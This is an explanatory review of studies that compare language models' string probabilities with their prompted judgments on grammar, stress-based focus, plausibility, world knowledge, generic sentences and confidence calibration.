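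Familiar combinations of content words explain little of the models' success on BLiMP. White and Arase looked up combinations such as a verb and its object in a large collection of American English. The share that never occurred there rose from 9.3% in the original BLiMP to 86.3% in the version with very rare words, but average accuracy fell by only 3.7 points. Sequences of endings and function words are still common in the new sentences, so the small drop in accuracy doesn't rule out every shortcut.

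People had trouble with the rare words too. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs from 12 paradigms, including eight chosen because the models' accuracy had fallen. In those eight, the speakers couldn't decide on 15.6% of the pairs with common words and 32.5% of those with very rare words, often because they didn't know a word. When they did decide, they were right on 97.7% of the pairs with common words and 87.7% of those with very rare words.

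White and Arase then left out the pairs on which fewer than two of the three speakers had chosen the intended sentence. On yes/no questions, this reduced the models' loss in the eight paradigms from 6.7 to 4.2 points. Some of the apparent loss therefore came from pairs that people couldn't judge reliably either. Much of the rest may come from missing knowledge of vocabulary rather than of general rules.

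### Different wordings of one answer

Using a model's probabilities to choose between answers can go wrong because one idea can have many wordings. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what someone should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but a model may assign much more probability to "bathtub", which isn't an option. This leaves less for "whirlpool bath", so a wrong option such as "puddle" may get a higher probability.

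The wording of an answer can change whether a model ranks it above a competing answer. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 assigns "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but assigns "U.S. of A." a lower probability than "Canada".

Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by comparing an answer's probability after the question with its probability after a generic opening:

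score = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | generic opening)

In one example, the model must complete "The bar closed because" with either "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". The generic opening is "because". GPT-3 assigns "it was crowded" the higher probability, but "it was 3 AM" gets the higher score because mentioning a bar closing raises its probability more. The calculation resembles SLOR, except that it subtracts the probability of the whole answer after the generic opening instead of the frequencies of its words.

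Across GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes, the corrected score was best or tied for best on 62.5% to 86.7% of the multiple-choice tests. On a set of science questions, it raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0%.

Correcting for how common a phrase is did not consistently give the best results on three tests. One was a set of easy science questions whose right answers were often stock phrases, so the correction removed a useful clue. The largest model's accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3%. Another test depended on whether an ending made sense in itself, and mean log probability did best. The third consisted of yes/no questions that were too hard for most of the models by any method.

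To test whether competition between wordings was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed a set of questions about causes and effects. The model received each answer first and had to predict the same continuation every time, so no wordings competed. For a question about why a bar closed, "it was 3 AM" had a log probability of about −16 in the original order, and "it was 3:30 AM" about −20. In the reversed order, the bar's closing had a log probability of about −12 after either answer.

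Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason why uncorrected probabilities do badly, but their accuracy figures don't show this clearly. Reversing the questions raised the accuracy of uncorrected probabilities in four of the eight models but lowered it in three, including the largest (from 85.2% to 83.6%). For that model, the corrected score reached 89.2% accuracy with the questions in their original order. They note that the reversed questions may be less natural, but the correction may also help for reasons other than competition.

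Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition could affect a model's choice. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. That leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of it belonged to other words for a puddle, the total for "puddle" would be only 0.45. In general, competition cannot change the choice if

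1 − (total probability of the options) < P(top option) − P(second option)

Listing the options in the prompt and including worked examples is a simple way to meet this condition. With two examples, competition between wordings could have changed the answers of instruction-tuned models in at most 5% of cases.

Listing the options greatly increased the options' total probability in two base models, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, but the models' accuracy dropped substantially. For models that did benefit from seeing the options, Holtzman and colleagues' correction generally lowered accuracy. The correction is also biased against answers that suit many questions, because they have a high probability after the generic opening and so lose more in the subtraction.

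### Formatting that a model rarely produces

In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) tested models on focus, the use of stress to show which part of a sentence matters, and found that large models' stated judgments were much more accurate than their string probabilities. For example, "Lucy only SWAM yesterday" means that she did nothing else yesterday, while "Lucy only swam YESTERDAY" means that she didn't swim on other days.

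The test has 282 handmade sentence pairs of six kinds. The two sentences in a pair differ only in which word is stressed. Both are grammatical, but only one fits the context.

| Kind | Pairs | Context, in brief | Sentence | Stress that fits | Stress that does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only" | 52 | The pub serves drinks at the bar and nowhere else | Larry's Pub only serves drinks at the bar | bar | drinks |
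| Answer to a question | 50 | Someone asks who received a book from Phil | Phil gave a book to the senator | senator | book |
| "Too" | 50 | The senior engineer got a bonus | and the junior engineer got a bonus, too | junior | bonus |
| "Mostly", "usually" | 40 | Dolly mostly pays cash for rugs | Dolly mostly uses cash to buy rugs | cash | rugs |
| Denial | 40 | Sarah considered a green shirt but bought a red one | Sarah didn't buy the green shirt | green | shirt |
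| Contrast after a denial | 50 | Sandy left the lock alone | The door is still locked | locked | door |

Pasternak marked the stressed words in eight ways, including capitals and codes for bold and italics, such as HTML tags. This gave 2,256 pairs. Pasternak tested 17 instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, ranging from 600 million to 35 billion parameters.

Pasternak tested each model by string probability, forced choice and yes/no judgment, with two prompts for each kind of question. Pasternak combined the forced-choice answers across both orders of a pair, and the yes/no answers across its two sentences, to cancel any general bias toward "A" or "Yes".

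String probability was above chance for every model, and in the smaller models it did better than both kinds of prompt. Forced choice improved with model size and did significantly better than string probability in five combinations of model and prompt. Four of these involved larger Gemma 4 models, where the margin was wide. Gemma 4 31B reached 95.3% with one prompt and 91.7% with the other, and did better than its string probabilities on all six kinds of pair. Yes/no judgments generally did worse than forced choice.

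As a check, Pasternak removed the contexts. Larger models still scored slightly above chance, so some sentences revealed the answer. But accuracy was much higher with the contexts, which shows that the models used them.

Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely add bold tags or capitals unless the text already contains some. String probability includes the probability of producing this formatting, while in a forced choice the formatting is already in the prompt. But both sentences in a pair contain the same marks, so if the marks lowered both probabilities equally, the comparison would not change. The explanation therefore works only if the size of the reduction depends on where the marks appear, for example if a tag is less probable before a verb than before the last noun.

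To test this explanation, Pasternak replaced the usual formatting with ten invented markers, such as "$:#" before the stressed word and "#:$" after it. If unusual style was the problem, these markers should lower accuracy more for string probability than for forced choice.

Forced choice lost less accuracy than string probability in nearly every model, and the number of combinations in which it was significantly better rose from five to twelve. The difference remained when Pasternak allowed for string probability's higher starting scores in many models. Yes/no judgments fell to about chance, but string probability was still above chance for all 17 models, so the models had learned something about focus that extends beyond familiar formatting.

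The experiment supports the style explanation, but a forced-choice prompt may also help the model work out what an unfamiliar marker means, because it shows the marker around two different words. A sentence on its own gives less help. Pasternak also considers the side-by-side comparison an advantage, and the poor yes/no results suggest that it may be the more important one. Using the same marker in the context before measuring string probability would help separate the two explanations.

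Instruction tuning may also contribute to the gap. White and Arase found that it lowered Gemma 4 31B's string-probability accuracy by more than 18 points on sentences without special formatting. Pasternak tested no base models, so the experiments can't show how much of the gap comes from instruction tuning. They do show that a low string-probability score can come from a flaw in the measure, since the same model may do very well on the same pairs when asked about them.

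### Benchmark labels that speakers reject

All of these comparisons assume that the benchmark has labeled the right sentence as acceptable. In Tang and Qu's data, at most half of the human judges agreed with the label for 5.5% of the BLiMP pairs and 6.6% of the Quebec French pairs. Such a label isn't necessarily wrong. In one French pair, the verb after "the majority of Pierre's friends" is plural in one sentence and singular in the other. Speakers were evenly divided, perhaps because both forms are in use.

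Labels like these can explain only a small part of the models' errors. A model that always matched the majority human judgment would still score at least 94.5% on those BLiMP pairs, while string probabilities often give scores of around 80% on the full benchmark.

Benchmark developers may use language models to check labels because human judges are slow and expensive, but Tang and Qu found that this makes a benchmark easier. They had Gemini 3.8 Flash rate the sentences and removed every pair in which it did not rate the intended sentence higher. Ten smaller open models then scored 5.6 percentage points higher by string probability, while removing the same number of pairs at random did not change their scores. In Dutch, the increase over random removal was 1.6 points.

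Filtering the French pairs by Gemini's ratings removed 426 of them, but people had rejected the labels of only 85 of those. People had accepted the labels of the other 341, but the smaller models did worse on them than on the rest. The filter also kept 27 pairs whose labels people had rejected. All ten models scored higher on the Gemini-filtered version than on one filtered by people, by an average of 3.4 points. On BLiMP, where the filter removed only 31 pairs, the average score was the same on both versions.

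The order of the ten models hardly changed, so a benchmark filtered this way can still show which models are better. It is less useful for showing how far models differ from people, because it leaves out many of the sentences on which they differ. Tang and Qu recommend having several people judge the pairs that a language model flags, instead of deleting those pairs.

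## Judging plausibility and world knowledge

Researchers use string probabilities and prompted judgments to test what a model has learned about the world as well as about language. Many of these tests concern semantic plausibility, the degree to which the event a sentence describes fits what people know about the world. Plausibility differs from both grammaticality and truth:

| Property | Has it | Lacks it |
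|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | The actor has won the award | The actor have won the award |
| Plausibility | The actor won the award | The actor won the battle |
| Truth | Canberra is the capital of Australia | Sydney is the capital of Australia |

The sentence about Sydney is grammatical and plausible, but false. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) notes that any event that has happened is plausible, but many plausible events have never happened. Plausibility also doesn't carry over reliably between general and specific statements. It is plausible that a person gives birth but not that a man does, and plausible that a baby fits inside a shoebox but not that a person does.

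### Why probability should suit plausibility

Grammar tests use matched sentence pairs to cancel out the effect of how often people want to express a message. That effect is useful for judging plausibility, because people write about actors winning awards more often than about actors winning battles.

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, string probability from base models distinguished plausible sentences from implausible ones better than a classifier trained to detect bad grammar did, although the classifier did better on grammar.

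How often people describe something is a poor guide to how often it happens. People seldom write that bananas are yellow or that wheels are round, because their readers already know. Researchers call this reporting bias. People also repeat some falsehoods very often, such as the myth that humans use only 10% of their brains. A model trained on ordinary text may assign that myth a higher probability than a correct statement about the brain.

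### Plausible and implausible events

In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of three 7-billion-parameter models: Mistral, Falcon and MPT. They used about 800 groups of sentences from earlier psychological studies. In some groups, the implausible sentence swaps the participants of the plausible one, so word frequency can't explain a model's preference. In others, only the object changes.

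The table shows how often each model gave the plausible sentence the higher string probability, with the base version first and the tuned version second. The figures for people show how often the plausible sentence had the higher average rating on a seven-point scale.

| Pair | People | Mistral | Falcon | MPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher bought the laptop / The laptop bought the teacher | 100% | 95%, 93% | 97%, 94% | 93%, 93% |
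| The nanny tutored the boy / The boy tutored the nanny | 95% | 82%, 73% | 79%, 74% | 71%, 71% |
| The actor won the award / The actor won the battle | 99% | 91%, 93% | 92%, 91% | 93%, 93% |

The models did worst on sentence pairs like the one about the nanny and the boy, where swapping the two makes the event unlikely but still possible. Tuning made little difference elsewhere, but it lowered Mistral's and Falcon's scores on these pairs, mainly for sentences in the active voice.

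Kauf and colleagues then tried four prompts without worked examples. Falcon and MPT stayed at about chance with all four. Mistral's results depended on the prompt, as its scores on the nanny-and-boy pairs show.

| Method | Chance | Mistral, base | Mistral, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| String probability | 50% | 82% | 73% |
| Forced choice | 50% | 63% | 84% |
| Yes/no, with a definition of plausibility | 50% | 50% | 50% |
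| Rating from 1 to 7 | 50% | 46% | 61% |
| Yes/no, without a definition | 25% | 14% | 46% |

Chance is lower in the last row because the model had to judge both sentences of a pair correctly. A model that answers "yes" to everything would score zero, so a bias toward one answer may explain why base Mistral scored below chance.

Kauf and colleagues conclude that log probabilities are the more reliable measure, and for these models they were. But the highest score on these pairs was 84%, which tuned Mistral achieved with a forced-choice prompt. Its string probabilities gave a score 11 percentage points lower, so relying on them alone would have underestimated the model. Kauf and colleagues acknowledge that larger models or tailored prompts might do better.

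### Plausibility in context

Context can make a strange sentence sensible. "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail" is odd by itself, but not after "The girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween." Kauf and colleagues tested the same six models on 100 such items. They compared the probabilities each model gave the odd sentence after a helpful context and after an unhelpful one, such as "Anna was definitely a very cute child."

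The models assigned the word "beak" a higher probability after the helpful context in 90% to 99% of the items. For the whole sentence, they did so in 76% to 84%. Once a model has processed "beak", a yellow tail is less unexpected, even if nothing has explained the beak.

Kauf and colleagues also compared the models with people who had judged whether each sentence made sense. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns of judgment, the tuned models' probabilities at the critical word scored 0.40 to 0.51, while their yes/no answers scored 0.13 to 0.30. The tuned models' answers broadly followed people's, but the models accepted too many odd sentences when no context explained them.

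### Elements of World Knowledge

A model could score "The fox chased the rabbit" higher than "The rabbit chased the fox" simply because the first sentence is more common. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark designed to prevent this. Each item has two contexts and two target sentences, and each target fits only one of the contexts. For example, if a piano is in front of Ali and Ali turns left, the piano is now on Ali's right, but if Ali turns right, it is on Ali's left.

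The benchmark compares the probability of the *same* target after each context. With C₁ and C₂ for the contexts and T₁ and T₂ for the targets that fit them, a model gets full marks if

P(T₁ | C₁) > P(T₁ | C₂) and P(T₂ | C₂) > P(T₂ | C₁)

The model gets half a point if only one of these holds, so guessing yields 50%. Made-up surprisals show why the comparison is made this way.

| Target | After "Ali turns left" | After "Ali turns right" |
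|---|---|---|
| The piano is right of Ali | 20 bits | 22 bits |
| The piano is left of Ali | 17 bits | 16 bits |

This model always assigns a higher probability to "left of Ali" than to "right of Ali", but each phrase is more probable in the context where it is correct. Comparing each phrase's probability across the two contexts shows this because it cancels the general preference for "left". Comparing the two phrases with each other would wrongly suggest that the direction Ali turns has no effect on the model's probabilities.

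Ivanova and colleagues filled in templates with different names and objects to make 4,374 items in 11 areas of knowledge. They tested 20 open models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters. The best model by log probability was the tuned version of Falcon 40B, which scored 80%, compared with 95% for people. The table shows six of the areas.

| Area | Example of a context and its target | Average model | Best model | People |
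|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interactions | One person is polite to another, so is respecting them | 85.9% | 94.5% | 100% |
| Social relations | One person pays another's salary, so is their boss | 76.1% | 85.6% | 99.2% |
| Physical dynamics | A speck on a ball is rotating, so the ball is rolling | 70.6% | 92.0% | 83.3% |
| Physical interactions | Someone dropped an object, so it is moving toward the ground | 67.2% | 75.9% | 91.0% |
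| Material properties | Someone can see through an object, so it is transparent | 66.9% | 75.5% | 92.1% |
| Spatial relations | One object is left of another, so the other is on its right | 61.5% | 74.9% | 95.8% |

The models did best on social knowledge and worst on spatial knowledge. Reporting bias may be one reason, since people can see where things are and have little need to write it down. The areas also differ in sentence length and word frequency, but differences in performance remained when Ivanova and colleagues controlled for both.

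Associations between words also affected the language models' results. A simple baseline that added up the meanings of the words in each sentence, ignoring their order, scored only 39%. But the models, unlike people, tended to do better where this baseline did better.

Ivanova and colleagues also asked the models either to rate each combination from 1 to 5 or to choose the context that better suited a target. They included two worked examples and allowed only valid numbers as replies. Log probabilities still did better in nearly every case.

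Many models gave the same rating to everything, which earned half a point under the scoring rule. When Ivanova and colleagues required the fitting combination to have a strictly higher rating, the best model on this task, Llama 3 70B, scored 59%. MPT 7B fell to 2%, although it scored 73% by log probability. Part of this loss comes from ties on the coarse rating scale, and weighting the ratings by their probabilities would have broken many of those ties.

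People's judgments depended much less on the method. In a pilot study, their ratings and choices correlated at 0.96. But they made some mistakes. For example, many accepted that a bakery north of Chao is south of him once he turns around.

### Related words and impossible events

Probabilities can also mislead when an impossible event involves words that often occur together. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, gave 35 base models sentences with different endings:

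| "The cure for the disease was discovered by the …" | Possible? | Typical? | Related to the topic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| patient | Yes | No | Yes |
| guest | Yes | No | No |
| medication | No | No | Yes |
| stamp | No | No | No |

The models generally assigned "doctor" a higher probability than either impossible ending. But when the choice was between an unrelated possible ending and a related impossible one, such as "guest" and "medication", every model scored at or below chance. A guest could discover a cure and a medication couldn't, but medications come up far more often in text about disease. The models trained on Mandarin also scored at or below chance on this comparison in that language.

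Larger models did no better on this comparison. In the Pythia family, which ranges from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, accuracy never rose above chance during training, while accuracy on the other comparisons generally improved. Michaelov and colleagues tested only 154 English and 57 Mandarin sentence pairs per comparison, and all the impossible events gave a lifeless thing a role that requires a living one. They also didn't ask the models any questions, so the models may have learned that medications can't discover anything, even though the association between words outweighed that knowledge.

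*Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) used phrases such as "baking a cake inside" followed by "an oven" (probable), "an airfryer" (improbable), "a freezer" (impossible) or "a sigh" (inconceivable). People sorted the phrases into these categories consistently, but when they rated the events' likelihood from 0 to 100, they put both the impossible and the inconceivable ones near zero. Language models' probabilities did distinguish between those two categories.

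String probabilities from GPT-2 and Llama 3 models separated all four categories and predicted people's likelihood ratings. This doesn't contradict Michaelov and colleagues, because the *Shades of Zero* phrases weren't designed to make possibility and relatedness conflict. A freezer is more closely related to baking than a sigh is, so word associations may have helped the models.

Plausibility may have little effect on a small model's probabilities even without such a conflict. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) used Turkish sentences with two possible structures and varied which one was more plausible. People chose one structure 26.3% of the time when it was less plausible and 65.2% when it was more plausible. A Turkish GPT-2 model favored that structure 30% of the time in both cases, and the rate for a model with 1.5 billion parameters rose only from 50% to 60%.

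### Generic sentences

A generic sentence, such as "Lions have manes", describes a kind of thing. People readily accept "Lions have manes" but not "Lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes. They also accept "Mosquitoes carry malaria", although few mosquitoes do.

*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) compared models with people on 84 generics. Six tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters rated each sentence from −3 (definitely reject) to +3 (definitely accept), the scale people had used in an earlier study. The researchers also calculated SLOR and the mean log probability of the property given the kind, such as "carry malaria" after "Mosquitoes". The table shows how each measure correlates with people's ratings.

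| Model | Stated rating | Property given the kind | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

Here the stated judgments did better in every model, including a version of Mistral 7B, probably mainly because the generics are not matched pairs. "Lions have manes" and "Mosquitoes carry malaria" differ in every word, so their probabilities also reflect word frequency, length and how often people mention the property. SLOR corrects for word frequency and length and still did worse, so how often people mention a property may matter a great deal.

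The study's other results support the same conclusion. People's ratings depend on both how common a property is within the kind and how well it distinguishes the kind from others. In five of the six models, the probability of the property depended more on how distinctive it was than on how common it was. Reporting bias would produce this pattern, since writers have more reason to mention a lion's mane than to mention that many lions are male.

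Stated ratings have their own bias, because they depended most on whether the model considered the sentence factually accurate, which is not quite the same as whether people find it acceptable. Almost every model rejected "Ducks are female" and "Lions are male", while people were nearly neutral about them. This may be why newer models' ratings weren't always closer to people's. On the 64 generics that describe a property, ratings from Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash, which reason before they answer, correlated with people's at 0.68 and 0.58, while those from the older Gemma 2 9B correlated at 0.83.

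### When stated judgments do better

Kauf et al. and Ivanova et al. used comparisons that cancel most of the unwanted influences on probability. The generics study didn't, which put its probability measures at a disadvantage. To compare the methods more fairly, researchers could pair "Lions have manes" with "Tigers have manes" and measure the probability of "have manes" after "Lions" and after "Tigers".

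However, Pasternak's pairs were matched too, and forced choice still did much better than probabilities in the larger Gemma 4 models. Tuned Mistral showed the same pattern on the nanny-and-boy pairs. So probabilities have the clearest advantage when the pairs are well matched and the model is bad at following the prompt. Many of the models in the two 2024 studies were bad at this, as their identical ratings and chance-level answers show.

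Prompts have also become more elaborate. *STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026) had models judge sets of four sentences that differ only in who performs an action. In one set, the person catching a soccer ball with their hands on a soccer field is a goalie (clearly plausible), a referee (somewhat plausible), a hockey player (somewhat implausible) or a ballerina (clearly implausible). Before giving a verdict, the model had to make the best case for moving the sentence up one level and for moving it down one level.

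Eight psycholinguistics students judged 120 of these sentences. Of six models, only GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another. This shows that prompted judgments can be good, but Baghel and colleagues didn't test whether they are better than string probabilities.

The best model judged only 57% of the somewhat implausible sentences correctly. The students also disagreed most about sentences near the boundary between plausible and implausible, so some of these errors may reflect uncertainty about where it lies rather than missing world knowledge.

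## Judging whether an answer is true

A model may assign a higher probability to a common falsehood, such as the myth about the human brain, than to the truth. To test whether a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, researchers need to measure its confidence in each answer. They use four measures, which can differ widely for the same answer.

### Four measures of confidence

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Canberra". The values in this table are invented.

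| Measure | How researchers obtain it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | Multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens, given the question | 0.30 |
| Sampling agreement | Generate ten answers at random and count those that mean "Canberra" | 0.70 |
| Probability of "True" | Show the model the question and its answer, ask whether the answer is true, and read off P("True") | 0.85 |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model to write down how likely its answer is to be right | "95%" |

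The first two differ because the model can express the same answer in several ways. If "Canberra" has a probability of 0.30, "The capital is Canberra" 0.25 and "It's Canberra" 0.15, their shared meaning has a total probability of 0.70. Sampling agreement estimates this total, so it largely avoids the competition among wordings described earlier. But ten samples allow only eleven possible values, and someone has to decide which answers mean the same thing.

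The probability of "True" is a yes/no judgment about an answer. Stated confidence is generated text, so the number may not match any of the other three. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model can have reliable token probabilities and unreliable stated confidence, or the reverse.

### Calibration and discrimination

A measure of confidence is calibrated if its values match how often the model is right, so that 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are correct. It discriminates if right answers get higher values than wrong ones. AUC measures discrimination, as it did for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Here it is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer gets the higher value, with a tie counting as half.

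A measure can have one property without the other. In this invented example, three models each answer ten questions and get six right.

| Model | Confidence in the six right answers | Confidence in the four wrong answers | Calibration error | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% for all | 60% for all | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| B | 95% for all | 85% for all | 0.37 | 1 | 0.29 |
| C | 80% for four, 40% for two | 80% for one, 40% for three | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

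To find the calibration error, researchers group answers with similar confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. For model B this gives 0.6 × |1 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0 − 0.85| = 0.37. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better, and the score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

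Model A's confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust, even though it is perfectly calibrated. Model B is far too confident, but all its 95% answers are correct and all its 85% answers are wrong, so a developer could correct it by mapping 95% to 100% and 85% to 0%. No rescaling would help model A. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) explains that AUC stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the values.

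Real models can resemble model B. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), Microsoft-Decision-1 had an AUC of 0.811 and a calibration error of 0.331 on medical questions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the stated confidence of four models had calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.27, which fell to between 0.005 and 0.032 after rescaling. A model can therefore be poorly calibrated because of how it uses the scale, even when its confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

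### Early results for base and tuned models

Jiang, Araki and colleagues found in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) that the answer probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 were poorly calibrated. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic had much better results with larger base models in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, and the largest models' probabilities for the option letters were well calibrated as long as the prompt listed the options. The researchers expected poor calibration without the list, because wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", would compete for probability.

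They also introduced P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when assessing its own answer. These values were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50% without worked examples, but reasonably well calibrated with 20. The examples improved calibration more than AUC, so they seem mainly to have taught the models how to use the scale. Showing a model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, especially for short answers.

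A model tuned with human feedback looked badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. With two options, for example, that temperature lowers a probability of 0.99 to about 0.86.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found, by contrast, that tuned models' stated confidence is usually better calibrated than their internal probabilities. The table gives calibration errors on trivia questions (TriviaQA) and science questions (SciQ). For the last column, the model made four guesses and stated a probability for each, and the researchers kept the guess with the highest probability.

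| Model | TriviaQA, agreement | TriviaQA, stated | SciQ, agreement | SciQ, stated | SciQ, stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

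On the science questions, asking only for a confidence level helped little, and it made both Claude models worse. The large improvement came from having the model consider alternatives.

Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers, which they used to estimate the models' probabilities because many companies didn't provide them. The comparison is therefore also weaker evidence about token probabilities than it seems. It doesn't contradict the results of Kadavath and colleagues, who mostly studied base models and read probabilities directly.

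### Why tuning can harm calibration

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why sampling agreement should be calibrated in base models. Pretraining lowers the average surprisal of text. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.7 on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time, and that there is only one alternative. The average surprisal of the right answer is

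0.6 × log₂(1/0.7) + 0.4 × log₂(1/0.3) ≈ 1.004 bits

If the model lowered the 0.7 to 0.6, the average would fall to 0.971 bits. Pretraining should make such an easy improvement, as long as the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Training on people's preferences optimizes for a different goal, so it can undo the calibration. Step-by-step reasoning can undo it too, because the model often can't predict its answer before reasoning.

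To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question from models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and the small ones were about as well calibrated as the large ones. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the version trained only on example responses was better calibrated than the version also trained on preferences. Base models were underconfident when they reasoned through school math problems, because their most common answer was nearly always right even when many samples gave other answers.

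Training on example responses may still do some harm. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measured how far models' random choices departed from a requested distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1. For OLMo 2, the error rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after training on examples, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. This task differs from answering questions, but the result is a reason to be careful with sampling agreement in tuned models.

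In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared base and tuned versions of six models on four-option MMLU questions. For the last two columns of the table, they asked each model about each of the four options separately. The tuned models used their normal chat format.

| Model | Option letter, base | Option letter, tuned | P("True"), tuned | Stated percentage, tuned |
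|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Tuning raised accuracy, but it also raised the calibration error of every model, making their probabilities less reliable. Most of the increase in calibration error came from the tuning itself, and the chat format added a little more.

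Stated confidence did far worse here than in Tian and colleagues' study, probably because the studies were designed differently. Here the model rated each of the four options separately, so its ratings could add up to more than 100%, unlike the probabilities of the four letters. A model that rates every option at 90% has a calibration error of 0.65, because only a quarter of the options are right. Tian and colleagues scored only the answer that the model chose.

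A low calibration error can also be misleading. Like model A, the base version of Gemma 3 4B was calibrated without being informative. Its calibration error for the probability of "True" was 0.02, but its Brier score was 0.188, the score a model would get by giving every option 25%.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own earlier reply than when the user supplied it. The average difference was 16 percentage points for the probability of "True" and 18 for stated percentages.

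### Newer models and reasoning

Stated confidence can separate current models' correct answers from their wrong ones very well. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 trivia questions. Stated confidence had an AUC of 0.937 for Sonnet and 0.956 for DeepSeek. Agreement between the answer and three further samples had an AUC of only 0.790 and 0.765, partly because three samples allow only four possible values, which produces many ties. These figures are rough, since the models made only eight and nine errors.

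When Meyer and colleagues reworded their question about the same answers without changing its meaning, confidence in 4% to 9% of the answers crossed an 80% threshold. A user who accepted only answers above that threshold would sometimes decide differently because of the wording alone.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been in a particular place. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% each time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, and nearly always stated either about 25% or at least 80%.

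A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, almost the same as the best models, but answered only 70.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Someone who was right 70.5% of the time and stated 70.5% confidence in every answer would score 0.208, and the same baseline at Gemini's accuracy is 0.143. The volunteer therefore improved on the baseline for their accuracy by much more than Gemini did, although one person is too few to represent people in general.

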